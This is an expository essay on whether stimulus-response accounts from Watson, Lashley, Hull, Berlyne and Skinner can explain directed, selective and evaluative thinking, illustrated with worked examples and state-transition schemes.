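# Can stimulus-response accounts explain directed, selective and evaluative thought?

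## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Behaviourism was a movement in psychology and philosophy that explained what people and animals do by the events acting on them and their training from earlier events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* dates its popularity from about the 1920s to the middle decades of the twentieth century, after which cognitive science displaced it. John B. Watson, the American psychologist who named the movement, meant it to explain thinking too, which he took to be a kind of silent speech. His critics replied that people direct their own thinking, choose what to attend to and reject their own mistakes, and that no series of reactions amounts to this. A version of the disagreement now appears in arguments about language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text.

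A referee reads a paper for a journal and recommends rejection. A week later she rereads it, having learned nothing new about it, and recommends acceptance. The words on the page were the same both times, so it is unclear what she was reacting to. Her reversal is a changed verdict, which means a different judgement by the same judge on the same evidence. Whether changed verdicts are a problem for behaviourism depends on what "stimulus" and "response" mean, and both behaviourists and their critics have used these words loosely.

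### Stimulus, response, conditioning

A stimulus is an event that brings about a response and that an observer can specify without mentioning the response. Behaviourists differed over how much the two terms cover. Skinner (1931), in *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior*, defined a stimulus as a set of forces affecting a receptor, such as the retina, and a response as the activity of an effector, such as a muscle. Watson (1929), in *Behaviorism*, used both terms far more broadly. For him, a stimulus could be any object in the environment or any change in the animal's physiological condition, such as the hunger that follows when an experimenter withholds food. He also counted building a skyscraper and writing books as responses.

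The clause about specifying the stimulus independently is needed because, without it, a theorist could look at the referee's second verdict, call whatever produced it the stimulus, and never be wrong. Staddon, in *Operant Behavior*, points out that B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist after Watson, came close to this by letting stimulus and response each be defined by the other, so that a stimulus is whatever causes a response. Staddon defends the practice as normal in science, which is reasonable when a whole set of interlocking definitions makes predictions that can fail. But the practice doesn't help someone find out whether a stimulus explains one particular thought.

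Outer stimuli reach the senses from the environment. A central stimulus is an event inside the organism that is said to act as the stimulus for a further response. Behaviourist accounts explain thinking mainly through chains of central stimuli. Epstein (2009), in *Why Private Events Are Associative*, calls thinking "covert autochaining".

Conditioning is the process by which experience changes which stimuli produce which responses. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov gave dogs food while a bell rang. The food made them salivate from the start, and after enough pairings the bell alone did too. Watson generalized this, claiming that if stimulus A produces response 1 at birth, and something else, B, is presented with A a few times, B will produce response 1 on its own. He thought B could be any object in the universe. He held that an infant will fear almost anything if someone shows it to him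 and strikes a steel bar behind his head once or twice.

The same process builds larger units. If stimuli A, B and C call out responses 1, 2 and 3, and a further stimulus X accompanies all three often enough, X alone will call out all three responses. Watson's example is a drill command, where a few words set off a series of movements that the soldier first learned separately. He concluded from this that chains of simple conditioned responses could explain the most complicated adult habits.

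In a second kind, operant conditioning, the consequence of a response trains the animal. A hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, food arrives, and the rat becomes more likely to press the next time the light is on. Skinner (1937) defined conditioning as a change in reflex strength that an experimenter induces by presenting a reinforcing stimulus, here the food, in a certain temporal relation to behaviour. He used "strength" in a fairly definite sense. A reflex is strong if a faint stimulus can set it off and if the response comes quickly, outlasts the stimulus, and is large relative to the stimulus.

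### The claim in dispute

Someone who says that thinking is "just" a reaction to stimuli may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The mildest claim is that thought has causes, which most critics of behaviourism accept. A somewhat stronger claim is that stimuli are among those causes. This is hardly controversial either, since the referee would have reached no verdict without a paper to read. American Scientist's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes the discovery of the reflex as the discovery of forces that account for part of an organism's behaviour, a limited claim that needs no argument.

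The sufficiency claim goes much further: present stimuli, together with past conditioning, are enough to explain what a person thinks. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, stated it as an aim for a finished psychology, in which "given the stimuli the response can be predicted". He admitted in the next breath that this was "crass and raw in the extreme". Skinner was more careful in 1931. That behaviour is an exact function of the forces acting on the organism was for him "a hypothesis only", because no one had observed a correlation between behaviour as a whole and all those forces at once. What experimenters had observed was correlations between parts of the one and parts of the other. (He still ended the paper by remarking that it was difficult to find any aspect of behaviour that laws of his kind might not describe.)

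Only the sufficiency claim is in dispute here. Evidence that a cue influenced a judgement supports the weaker claim that stimuli are among the causes of thought, but people regularly offer such evidence as though it settled the sufficiency claim.

The label "behaviourism" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes methodological from analytical behaviourism. Methodological behaviourism holds that psychologists should study behaviour and leave mental states out of their science. Analytical behaviourism is a view about the meaning of mental words, on which saying that a man believes it is raining is saying how he tends to act. Psychological behaviourism is a theory of why organisms behave as they do, and it explains their behaviour by their environment and learning history. The sufficiency claim belongs to this psychological theory, and the other two doctrines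 don't depend on it. A researcher can insist on behavioural evidence for every hypothesis and still conclude from that evidence that her subjects have goals.

### Directed, selective and evaluative thought

A lot of mental life seems to fit the sufficiency claim. For example, a smell brings back a memory of a kitchen, and the word "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. The claim is harder to defend for more organised thinking.

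In directed thought, a problem or goal guides the steps until the thinker has settled it. For example, a woman at home at 8:10 works out whether she can catch the 8:40 train. She needs twelve minutes to walk to the station and five to buy a ticket, so she concludes that she can and stops there. A daydream might also start with the train and move on to the ticket office, but nothing would count as finishing it.

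Selective thought takes up some of what is present and leaves the rest, depending on the thinker's purpose. A diner with a nut allergy may check a menu for nuts without noticing the prices, while a diner who is short of money reads the same menu for the prices. Some behaviourists saw that this needed explaining. Edward Tolman accepted the stimulus-response framework as basic, but he wrote that only some stimuli are "allowed in" and that the animal then works these into something like a map of its surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* treats him, for this sort of reason, as a forerunner of cognitive psychology. The phrase "allowed in" leaves open what determines which stimuli get in.

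Evaluative thought means judging a claim, a step or an option by a standard, and being able to reject it. For example, a shopper mentally adds up the prices of the vegetables in his basket, gets £300 and rejects the figure. He judges his own result by his rough idea of what vegetables cost, which is not printed on anything in the basket.

Directed, selective and evaluative thought overlap in practice. A referee reads a paper to decide whether it should be published, skips the acknowledgements and concentrates on the proof, and judges the argument by what her field will accept.

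### Two schemes

The simplest way to write down a stimulus-response theory is

R = f(S)

where S is the stimulus, R the response and f a fixed map from one to the other. If f is fixed, the same stimulus must get the same response every time. Skinner printed this equation in 1931 as a description of a single reflex, and then almost at once printed another. If an experimenter sets off a reflex again and again at a steady rate, the response shrinks, although the stimulus has not changed. So he added a "third variable", A, and wrote R = f(S, A). He put conditioning, emotion and drive under the same heading, as changes in the strength of reflexes.

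Skinner was strict about what A could be. It had to be a condition of the experiment, something one can read off a clock or count, such as the number of times the experimenter has already set off the reflex. If a physiologist wanted to infer some exhausted substance at the junctions between nerve cells, that was the physiologist's affair. The more general scheme drops this restriction and adds a rule for how things change inside:

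R = f(S, state)

next state = g(S, state)

The function f gives the organism's response to a stimulus for each state it might be in, and g gives the state it is in after the stimulus. Staddon presents the scheme as two tables and illustrates it with a passenger on a bus. A blue car pulls up across the street and drives off, and the passenger does nothing, perhaps not even glancing at it. The next day the police ask him whether he saw a blue car.

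| Passenger's state | Answer to the police | State after a blue car appears |
|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the car | No | Has seen the car |
| Has seen the car | Yes | Has seen the car |

The middle column is f and the right-hand column is g. The car was plainly a stimulus in some sense, but it produced no response when it appeared. It only changed the state, and that change affected the answer to a question a day later.

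Learning is enough to show that f, the map from stimuli to responses, is not fixed. Pavlov's dogs did not salivate at the bell before training, but they salivated at the same bell afterwards. After reviewing decades of disputes over how to define learning, Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, offer a definition on which a system that has learned from some information reacts differently when it meets that information again. Someone who hears for the first time that Paris is the capital of France will react differently the second time. Behaviourists can hardly object, since radical behaviourism takes learning to be a change in the relation between stimuli and responses (Gallistel 1998, *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*). It makes little difference whether we describe this change as one map replacing another or as a single map that takes the system's state as a further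 input.

Even a single cell can respond to the same stimulus in different ways. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped pond animal that draws food into its mouth by beating its cilia, the fine hairs around the rim. The zoologist H. S. Jennings, whose 1906 report Staddon reproduces at length, let a cloud of irritating carmine grains drift into the current. The animal carried on feeding at first, then bent to one side, usually more than once. When that failed, it reversed the beat of its cilia to drive the grains away, and finally it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the carmine again, it contracted at once instead of repeating the earlier reactions. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it tore itself loose and swam off. Jennings remarked that the stimulus and all the external conditions were the same as at the beginning. More recent experiments, reviewed in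 *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, have found ordered sequences in *Stentor*'s avoidance reactions, and discrete changes of cell state when it learns to ignore a harmless touch.

So the fixed map has no serious defenders, and the example of a dog or a pond animal is enough to refute it without the referee. Someone could try to save it by calling the inner change another stimulus, which Watson's wide definition allows. But if no one can specify that inner stimulus except as "whatever made the response different this time", then calling it a stimulus only renames the state.

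### What the state is

Once everyone's theory includes a state, the argument is about what that state consists of. Staddon's answer is deflationary, because he treats a state as a class of equivalent histories. His thought experiment uses an unlimited supply of exact replicas of an animal, each given a different sequence of stimuli. If the replicas that received *abc*, *acb*, *abb* and *acc* respond identically to everything that comes afterwards, those four histories are equivalent, and saying that the animals are "in the same state" is a short way of saying so. Staddon finds it hard to see why radical behaviourists object to states defined this way, since they already group stimuli into classes and responses into classes. *Theoretical behaviorism* (Staddon, 2021) sets out the position he defends under that name, which adds such a state, conceptual rather than physiological, to stimulus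 and response.

This can look like a victory for the sufficiency claim. Apply the rule g over and over, and the response to a third stimulus comes out as

R = f(S3, g(S2, g(S1, starting state)))

which mentions nothing except stimuli and the state at the outset. But the same expansion works for a chess program, or for any other deterministic machine that takes inputs and keeps something between them. A chess program does depend on the moves its opponent has typed in. What makes it play chess is f, g and the starting state, and the list of moves is silent about all of those.

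The sufficiency claim is worth arguing over only if it restricts what the state may contain. The natural restriction is to allow only connections between stimuli and responses, at whatever strengths conditioning has left them, and any central stimuli still active. Clark Hull, who tried in the middle years of behaviourism to turn it into a system of postulates, wrote his scheme as S & O → R, where O stood for the organism and included such things as drive and habit strength. One can then ask whether a creature with nothing else in O could work out a train time or reject a wrong sum.

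There are three positions. The stimulus-response view holds that every mental activity is a response determined by present stimuli and past conditioning. The activity view holds that thinking includes a directing and evaluating activity that is not itself a reaction to stimuli. The internal-state view holds that representations, goals and procedures inside the thinker cause thought, and that these are neither stimuli nor an uncaused activity.

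Watson dismissed anything like the activity view. When the psychologist William McDougall argued that behaviour shows purpose, Watson classed purpose with the vital forces that biologists had learned to do without, which was more a dismissal than an argument. Skinner's objection to volition is stronger. He observed that the nineteenth-century physiologist Marshall Hall used "volition" essentially to mean the supposed antecedent of any movement for which nobody could observe a stimulus. An "activity" that a theorist infers only from a missing stimulus would likewise just label the lack of an observed cause. The internal-state view risks the same problem, because a "goal" inferred only from the response it is meant to explain is no more informative than a stimulus inferred in that way.

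## The behaviourist case: thought as a chain of internal stimuli

Watson thought that conditioned connections and central stimuli were enough to explain every kind of thinking. He defended this view in a paper for a philosophy congress at Oxford, where the question for debate was whether thinking is merely the action of language mechanisms. Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, denied ever really believing that thinking is only that. He admitted that some paragraphs in his recent book gave that impression, and explained that he had exaggerated to make the point clear to elementary students.

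Watson's corrected view was that "a whole man thinks with his whole body in each and in every part". A tennis player uses his whole body too, but if someone cuts a few muscles in his right arm, he plays like a novice. Watson thought that the muscles of the larynx and throat were similarly important in thinking. People who can't use them use something else, and he believed that deaf people think with their fingers, hands and faces. He thought most people rely on speech because they practise it more and because early humans needed their hands free for hunting and fighting. He guessed that from the age of three or four, people make a thousand verbal adjustments for every manual one. In his view, thinking was still "largely a verbal process", but the larynx had no special status.

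### A strange pan, and when thinking stops

Watson divided thinking into three kinds, though he called the division a guess. The first only runs through a habit, as when someone silently recites a poem or answers "four" to "two and two". He also included daydreaming in this kind, as a reaction to "deficiency stimuli" such as a lack of food or company. The second deals with problems a person has met before, but too rarely to have the answer ready, as when someone tries one formula after another on a piece of mathematics. The third deals with new problems. Watson's example was a man who suddenly loses his job and money and has a few hours to prepare for some new undertaking.

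Many psychologists wanted to reserve the word "thinking" for new problems. Watson saw no good reason to, because he thought that a man with a new problem behaves in essentially the same way as a rat in a maze for the first time. The rat runs into dead ends, goes back and tries again until it finds food. Then the stimuli driving it, hunger and unfamiliar surroundings, cease, and it goes to sleep. The man does the same with words, and he stops when a conclusion ends the stimuli driving him.

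Watson's evidence came from asking people to think aloud. In one case, a colleague staying in the same apartment noticed a shallow nickel pan on an adjustable stand, near a sink in the passage from the shower. The pan was about twenty inches long, and one end curved inwards in a half circle. When he asked what it was, Watson persuaded him to work it out aloud. The colleague said it looked a little like an invalid's table but would never hold a tray full of dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was an inventor, but said the man was a bank porter who looked like a prize-fighter and whose hands were too big for that sort of work. He got no further on the first day.

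On the second night the colleague wondered how the landlord could live as he did on a porter's wages. Watson told him that the man's wife was a hairdresser, and asked whether he had seen the sign on the door. The next morning he saw the pan again and guessed that it was for washing or weighing a baby, but the couple had no baby. Then he noticed that the curve would fit a person's neck, and realised that a customer put her neck against the pan while the hairdresser spread her hair over it. He smiled, sighed and turned at once to something else. Watson took this to be the equivalent of the rat's finding its food.

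Much of this fits Watson's account well. The colleague's guesses came in bursts, he kept going back to the pan, and he got the decisive fact from outside, when Watson mentioned the wife's trade. The account is weaker where a guess fails. Watson labels these points "cul de sac" and "blank wall", but a rat in a cul-de-sac faces an actual wall. The colleague gave up the idea that the pan was for weighing babies because he knew that the couple had no baby. Nothing in the passage prevented him from believing that the pan had this use. Watson needs the word "baby" to evoke the response "they have no baby", and that response to stop the guess. He says only that a line of words stops for the same reasons that a line of hand movements does.

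His stopping rule also does not distinguish a correct solution from a mistake that satisfies the thinker. If the colleague had been content with the invalid's table, the stimuli driving him would have stopped too.

Two other contributors to the symposium, Bartlett and Smith, objected that some thoughts respond to a general quality rather than to a particular stimulus. Someone who takes a bridle path around a hill because it is steep is responding to steepness, which many hills share. Watson replied with a story about a boy who pants and sweats as he climbs a hill with his mother, and she says, "Steep, isn't it?" At another hill she says it again and suggests going round. When he grows up and has to lay out a path, the sight of a hill calls out the word "steep", and "steep" calls out "turn right or left and circle".

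In this story the silent word is a response-produced stimulus, that is, a central stimulus caused by an earlier response. It is a response to the hill and a stimulus for the turn. This idea is useful because one word can connect many different hills with the same action. But Watson doesn't explain why a hill the man has never climbed should evoke the word.

### Lashley's puzzle about the frontal lobes

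Karl Lashley, a colleague of Watson's, complained in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness* (1923) that behaviourists had avoided the hardest part of the argument by dismissing their opponents' facts without showing how to explain them. He proposed to accept, at least provisionally, whatever people find by introspection (examining their own experience). He would then describe a machine, built on reflex principles alone, that had all the same features.

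He listed five arguments that his opponents drew from the way consciousness is organised: that it is unified, that it takes in only part of what exists, that a sense of self persists in it, that it can order and analyse its own contents, and that it is creative. Selective thought falls under the second argument, and directed and evaluative thought fall under the last two.

To show what creative thinking involves, Lashley recorded himself solving a problem about the brain. He had notes on how frontal lobe damage affected a learned habit. Destroying the lobes abolished the habit, but the animal could relearn it without them. Destroying either half alone left the habit intact.

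Lashley first thought of attention, which he associated with the frontal lobes from reading a book by the psychologist Pillsbury. If learning needs attention, and attention needs the frontal lobes, then an animal without them shouldn't be able to learn. But it could, so he felt more dissatisfied and dropped the idea. He then thought of parts that can do whatever the whole does, which reminded him of Hans Driesch, a biologist who argued that no machine could account for living things. The thought of Driesch provoked him. He felt himself shrug and raise his upper lip, and he dropped that idea too. Finally he thought of lazy-tongs, a lattice of identical crossed bars, and then of identical parts in the nervous system. He had a feeling of both hands raised with the fingers spread, and then of one hand going down, which represented losing part of the tissue while the rest still worked. His original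 dissatisfaction then subsided.

Lashley argued that when he introspected while working on a problem, he found only tension, a series of associations that broke off when the tension rose, and relief at the end. He then considered how his imaginary machine would handle the same problem.

A set, which is a readiness produced by a task or instruction, gives thought direction by determining which response a stimulus will get. The request for a solution keeps the machine active and strengthens its habits associated with phrases such as "frontal lobes" and "learning". Both phrases are linked to "attention", so together they evoke it, which is how the machine selects one association over others. It also ignores some stimuli altogether. If someone lightly brushes its casing while it is reading, a limb may scratch the spot as the reading continues. A pin makes it say "ouch" and look away from the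 book.

Evaluation is a conflict between movements. The machine has habits that make it lean forward at "yes" and "present", and backward at "no" and "absent". When an idea triggers both movements, they block each other and the machine has to go on to something else.

Lashley called this account "highly speculative", and his own example shows a problem with it. He rejected the attention idea because it contradicted his data and the next idea because he disliked Driesch, but in the machine these are much the same kind of event. Even the right answer is accepted partly because of its associations with the word "mechanism", which makes the machine relax. Lashley was fairly comfortable with this, since he believed that values are never rational and always rest on an emotional reaction. But he labelled one failure a logical conflict and the other an emotional one, so he could evidently tell them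 apart, and it is not obvious how the machine could.

Lashley also aimed for less than the sufficiency claim requires. He tried to reproduce what introspection reveals about solving a problem, after arguing that it reveals very little. A machine could have all the tension and relief he described and still get the wrong answer about the frontal lobes.

### Hull's chain, link by link

Clark Hull explained in some detail how one inner response sets off the next, which neither Watson nor Lashley had done. According to Gondra (2009), Hull began his theory after hearing Kurt Koffka speak at the University of Wisconsin in January 1925. Koffka belonged to the Gestalt school, a German school of psychology that explained perception and thinking by organised wholes instead of separate elements. Hull wanted an adequate answer to the school's criticism of Watson.

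*Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (Hull, 1930) starts from a series of events outside the organism. Suppose that five events, S1 to S5, follow one another a few seconds apart, and that an animal already responds to them with R1 to R5. At this stage the animal makes R2 after R1 only because S2 comes after S1 in the world, not because R1 causes R2.

But each response also produces an inner stimulus, such as the feel of the movement. The inner stimulus from R1, which Hull wrote as a small s1, is present when S2 arrives and evokes R2. Hull assumed that whatever stimulates an animal at about the time it responds tends to acquire the power to evoke that response on its own. So after one or more repetitions s1 can evoke R2, s2 can evoke R3, and so on. If S1 now occurs and the rest of the series does not, the animal still runs through all five responses:

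S1 → R1 → s1 → R2 → s2 → R3 → s3 → R4 → s4 → R5

Hull described this as a kind of replica of a piece of the world, which the animal carries with it, and he counted it as knowledge. The inner chain can also run faster than the events it copies. Suppose S5 injures the animal and R5 is flight. If the inner chain reaches s4 early enough, the animal flees before S5 happens. It is reacting to s4, which is already present, though it seems to be reacting to an event that hasn't happened yet.

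In this example R5 saves the animal. R2, R3 and R4 are useful only because each produces the stimulus for the next response, and Hull called such acts pure stimulus acts. As a demonstration, he suggested asking someone how he buttons his coat with one hand, and which finger, if any, he puts through the buttonhole. Most people can't say. If you forbid them to button the coat, their hand tends to creep to the usual place and go through the motions without a button, and then they can describe the final movement with some confidence.

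A pure stimulus act can also shrink, because it only needs to be large enough to produce its stimulus. Hull cited an observation by Edward Thorndike, who kept cats in a box and let some out only when they licked themselves and others only when they scratched. After long training, the lick became a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and the scratch became a brief wave of the paw. Hull thought that ordinary actions become a rudimentary kind of thought when they shrink like this and continue to serve as stimuli.

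### Adding a drive and a goal

A chain that runs in the order the animal learned it is not yet directed at anything. Hull agreed that simple chaining deserved its "ill repute" as a universal explanation. He added a drive stimulus that persists through the whole series, typically the recurring cramps of hunger.

The inner stimulus s1 occurs just before R2, so it acquires a link with R2. The drive stimulus is present throughout, so it acquires a link with every response, and the responses then compete. Hull made up some numbers to show what might happen just after R1:

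| Possible next response | Strength from s1 | Strength from the drive stimulus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| R4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| R5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

R5 is the strongest response, so the animal skips from R1 to the end of the series. This result depends on Hull's assumption that the drive stimulus is more strongly linked to responses nearer the goal, which he said experimenters still had to test.

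Hull's example from human thought was multiplication. A man asked for 49 × 67 writes out the steps and gets 3283. Asked again soon afterwards, he may say "3283" at once, because the intermediate steps have dropped out. This explains the second answer fairly well but the first much less so. Hull says only that habits from childhood arithmetic follow one another "in an orderly succession", when getting them into the right order is most of the task of multiplying.

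Hunger alone can't explain why an animal heads for one food and not another, since the cramps may be the same in both cases. Hull's answer was the anticipatory goal response, which he developed in *Goal Attraction and Directing Ideas Conceived as Habit Phenomena* (1931) and later tried to derive from explicit postulates. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) divided the goal response into a part that requires the food to be present, such as swallowing, and a small part that the animal can make while still on its way, such as salivating.

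In Hull's derivation, hunger comes to evoke the small response because it is present while the animal eats. Hunger is also present as the animal approaches the food, so the small response begins to occur then too. The response produces its own stimulus, which becomes linked to every step that leads to the food. On later occasions, the animal therefore carries a stimulus that tends to evoke those steps. Hull believed this to be "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas".

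A rat that learns to turn right in a T-shaped maze shows the appeal of this approach. UTEP's *Clark Hull* notes that saying the rat learns that one thing will lead to another suggests that it has an expectation. Hull could explain the same behaviour through salivation and its links to stimuli and responses. He could also explain why O. L. Tinklepaugh's monkeys, which had solved a problem expecting one kind of food, tended to refuse another kind that they would normally have eaten. In his account, the monkeys' anticipatory response was specific to the first food. When the full response couldn't follow, frustration weakened their tendency to eat the substitute.

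The mechanism also allows some flexibility. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, objected to the common view that a habit is a single, unvarying thing. A habit-family hierarchy is a group of different routes from the same starting point to the same goal. The stimulus from the anticipatory goal response is linked to all of them, so an animal whose favourite route is blocked can switch to another that leads to the same goal.

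Hull even defined right and wrong in these terms. In his 1937 system, a right response is one that leads to reinforcement, and a wrong one leads to extinction, the weakening of a conditioned response that goes unreinforced. If a situation evokes a wrong response strongly and a right one less strongly, the animal makes the wrong response several times, and each failure weakens it. Eventually the right response becomes the stronger one, and the animal switches to it although nothing outside the animal has changed.

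A behaviourist can therefore explain some changes of response to an unchanged situation, but this explanation requires a series of failures. The referee who reversed her verdict on a paper had not spent the week repeatedly recommending rejection without success. Hull acknowledged that none of his theorems extended to rational, morally responsible human beings.

### The 8:40 train as a chain

Hull's mechanism ought to apply to the woman who wants to catch the 8:40 train. The sight of the clock makes her say silently, "Ten past eight." A drive stimulus persists throughout, perhaps a tension in her stomach about being late for work. An anticipatory goal response accompanies it, some slight part of what she does when she boards a train. These stimuli and the word "station" evoke "twelve minutes to walk", and "ticket" evokes "five". "Twelve and five" evokes "seventeen", as it has since she was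 at school. With "ten past", it evokes "twenty-seven minutes past". "Twenty-seven" and "forty" evoke "in time", and the tension goes. Each of these words is a pure stimulus act, since none moves her nearer to the station.

The account is attractive and involves nothing mysterious. But "twelve and five" could also have evoked "sixty", since she learned her multiplication tables too. Something has to favour adding, and a behaviourist would say that the drive stimulus and the earlier words do so. "Ticket" could have evoked its price instead of the time it takes to buy one, and the behaviourist would have to give the same answer. It is easy to assign strengths after the event so that each correct word is the strongest response. To show that conditioning explains her conclusion, one would have to derive those strengths from her past, and neither Hull nor anyone else had measured them for a train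 of thought.

Suppose she says "seventy" instead of "seventeen" by mistake. A person would normally notice. In Lashley's version, "seventy minutes" would have to trigger an opposing response, perhaps "but it's only down the road", and the conflict would halt the chain. That could well happen, but only if she already has a suitable opposing response that is strong enough to interrupt.

### Could anyone observe the links?

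Nobody had seen these inner responses. Edward Titchener, the leading American defender of introspection, asked how a behaviourist could know that thinking occurred at all if he couldn't observe it. Watson replied that he inferred it, and gave an example. You hand a friend a gold cigarette case with a secret spring and tell him he can keep it if he can open it without force. You watch him try one thing after another for two minutes, then leave him alone in a room. Half an hour later he comes out smiling with the case open. You would assume that he had gone on doing much the same thing in the room. Watson claimed he was entitled to make the same kind of inference when someone sits still for an hour and then answers a hard question.

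Another contributor, Pear, borrowed William James's description of thought as a series of flights and perchings, and compared the behaviourist to an aerodrome mechanic who sees only the end of each descent. Watson asked what right Pear had to assume that the flight went differently when the mechanic wasn't looking. He added that physiologists count a gland's drops of saliva without being able to say what goes on inside it, and nobody concludes that the gland has no physiology.

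Lashley replied instead that introspection doesn't reveal the links either. People notice one idea and then another, but they don't experience how the first led to the second, or why they accepted a conclusion. His opponents were therefore inferring hidden processes just as he was.

These are good replies to someone who claims to observe thinking directly, but they give no reason to prefer conditioned links to other hidden processes. A defender of internal states can make the same inference from the same silence. Thinking aloud doesn't settle the question either. Everyone present could hear Watson's colleague say "neck" soon after he mentioned the curve of the pan, but not whether conditioning had connected the two.

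The muscular part of the theory was easier to test. Watson reported unpublished experiments in which Lashley recorded people's tongue movements. When someone whispered a sentence and then thought it, the two tracings had the same shape and differed only in size. But if the person did other work before thinking the sentence, the resemblance disappeared. Watson said this was no argument against him, because people can produce the same word with many combinations of muscles. That may be true, but he still counted the matching tracings as evidence for his theory.

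Electrical recording later gave the idea some support. In the early 1930s Edmund Jacobson detected faint activity in the speech muscles of people imagining words. Later in the decade Louis Max found activity in the arms and hands of deaf people while they worked on problems, much as Watson would have expected. These findings show that small movements often accompany thinking, but they do not establish whether thinking depends on them.

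An experiment in 1947 dealt with that question more directly. Scott Smith, an anaesthetist, let his colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare, a drug that stops the muscles from responding to the nerves, while they kept him breathing artificially. Smith, Brown, Toman and Goodman reported in *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine* that he remained conscious throughout and could afterwards describe what had happened around him. The experiment involved only one man, and he was not solving hard problems, but the result is difficult to reconcile with the view that each thought needs a muscular movement to set it off.

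This defeats the muscular version of the chain, but not every version. Hull had already considered, in a footnote, that pure stimulus acts might diminish to nothing and leave only a trace in the nervous system to do their job. He thought it unlikely, but said that his hypothesis could accommodate it. The cost is that a movement of the tongue is something one can record separately from the thought that follows it, whereas nobody at the time could do this for the supposed trace. A behaviourist who relies on such traces has to explain why they are stimuli and not simply states of the brain. (Lashley himself later turned against explanation by chains.)

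### Berlyne's theory of directed thinking

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist known for his work on curiosity, accepted that the links could be internal. His *Structure and Direction in Thinking* (1965) is a late attempt to explain directed thinking in stimulus-response terms. Its main idea is that conflict drives thinking. A person who has reasons both to believe and to doubt a statement has tendencies towards two incompatible responses. The conflict is uncomfortable and acts as a drive, so a thought that reduces it is reinforced, much as a hungry rat's action is reinforced when it brings food. Hunger and fear are poor explanations of why anyone works on a proof, and conflict is a better one. It also lets the behaviourist explain why someone would reopen a question she had already answered, if the old answer now conflicts with something else she is inclined to say.

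Berlyne also distinguished thoughts that represent a situation from thoughts that represent a change to it. A chess player thinks of a position, then of a move, and then of the position that would result. Thinking of the move is useful only if it leads her to think of the right resulting position, even in games she has never played before. Berlyne called the thought of the move a learned response. But a response that correctly turns one representation into another, even in new cases, is very close to what supporters of the internal-state view call a procedure. They could accept most of Berlyne's theory while changing little more than some vocabulary.

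## Skinner's account of thinking, and Chomsky's objection

In Hull's chains every thought needs a stimulus to set it off, so a behaviourist who finds none outside the thinker has to assume there is one inside. B. F. Skinner dropped the requirement for a stimulus. He thought much of what people and animals do has no triggering stimulus that anyone can find, and that psychologists should ask what has followed such behaviour in the past.

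### Operants

Skinner called a response a respondent if a particular stimulus elicits it, as food in the mouth elicits salivation. He called it an operant if the animal emits it without any obvious eliciting stimulus, as when a rat exploring a box happens to press a lever. The food that follows explains why the rat goes on to press the lever so often, though not why it first pressed it. Consequences therefore select among the things an animal does. An experimenter can build up quite complicated behaviour that the animal would never have produced on its own by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it.

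Stimuli still have a role. If the lever yields food only while a light is on, the light sets the occasion for pressing but doesn't force it, so a rat that has just eaten may ignore the light. The probability of a press depends on the light, on what pressing has led to before, and on how long the rat has gone without food.

Skinner explained what this meant for the will in a debate with the American philosopher Brand Blanshard. *The Problem of Consciousness* (Blanshard, 1967) contains Blanshard's argument that conscious motives and ideas affect what people do, and Skinner's reply. People say that a man acts when he wills to, and acts in a particular way to fulfil a purpose. Skinner thought an eliciting stimulus could explain some of what people attribute to the will, but by no means all of it. Stimulus-response theorists tried to explain the rest with a "total stimulating situation", but he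 complained that we often know only after the fact that such a situation has acted as a stimulus. In his own theory, "the stimulus is merely the occasion for action". An action starts, and is selected over others, because of its probability, which depends mainly on the contingencies of reinforcement, the relations between occasions, responses and consequences that the animal has met. He thought reinforcement was simply a better way of describing purpose.

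Skinner therefore refused to be counted among the stimulus-response theorists. But he accepted a loose form of the sufficiency claim, since he expected a person's present circumstances and past conditioning to explain everything the person does. His followers sharply distinguish his view from Hull's. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, classes theories like Hull's as mentalistic because they put unobservable links between the stimulus and the response. He quotes Abram Amsel, who worked in Hull's tradition, as conceding that these hypothetical stimuli and responses are no more observable than the constructs of cognitive psychologists.

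### Making a list

Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) applies the theory to thinking. He wrote that someone who chooses a course of action or thinks out a problem "is behaving", and that such a person controls himself as he would control anybody else, by changing the conditions on which his behaviour depends.

Suppose a hospital in another city offers a nurse a job. She is inclined both to accept and to refuse, and neither inclination is strong enough to make her act. She takes a sheet of paper and writes "£4,000 more", "two hours from Mum" and "no more night shifts". The last item reminds her how tired she was all winter. She rings the hospital and accepts.

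On Skinner's account, she wrote the list because doing so had been reinforced before, perhaps by ending a long spell of dithering. Having the words "no more night shifts" in front of her then made her more likely to accept. A friend could have had the same effect by mentioning the night shifts. For Skinner, deciding is behaviour that changes the conditions for one's own later behaviour. He saw no need for an act of will between the list and the phone call.

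One might object that she must first have decided to write the list. Skinner answered that writing a list is behaviour with a history like any other, and that one must eventually explain it by "variables lying outside the individual himself". This stops the regress. It also has a practical application, because people can learn to do such things better. In *How to Discover What You Have to Say*, Skinner (1981) gave students advice, based on his theory, on managing their own verbal behaviour.

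The theory is worse at explaining what she put on the list. Her past success with lists doesn't explain why she wrote down the night shifts and not the parking, or why the night shifts counted for more than her mother. Skinner would have looked for the answers in her history, but nobody has a record of it. He had the same problem with original ideas in science, where most of the relevant facts are lost, and he thought it enough to give a plausible account of how an idea might have occurred. He pointed out that William Harvey's discovery that blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through the lungs seems less miraculous once we learn that someone had already proposed that some of it goes that way. Such an account is fair as history, but it falls far short of the prediction and control that Skinner usually asked for.

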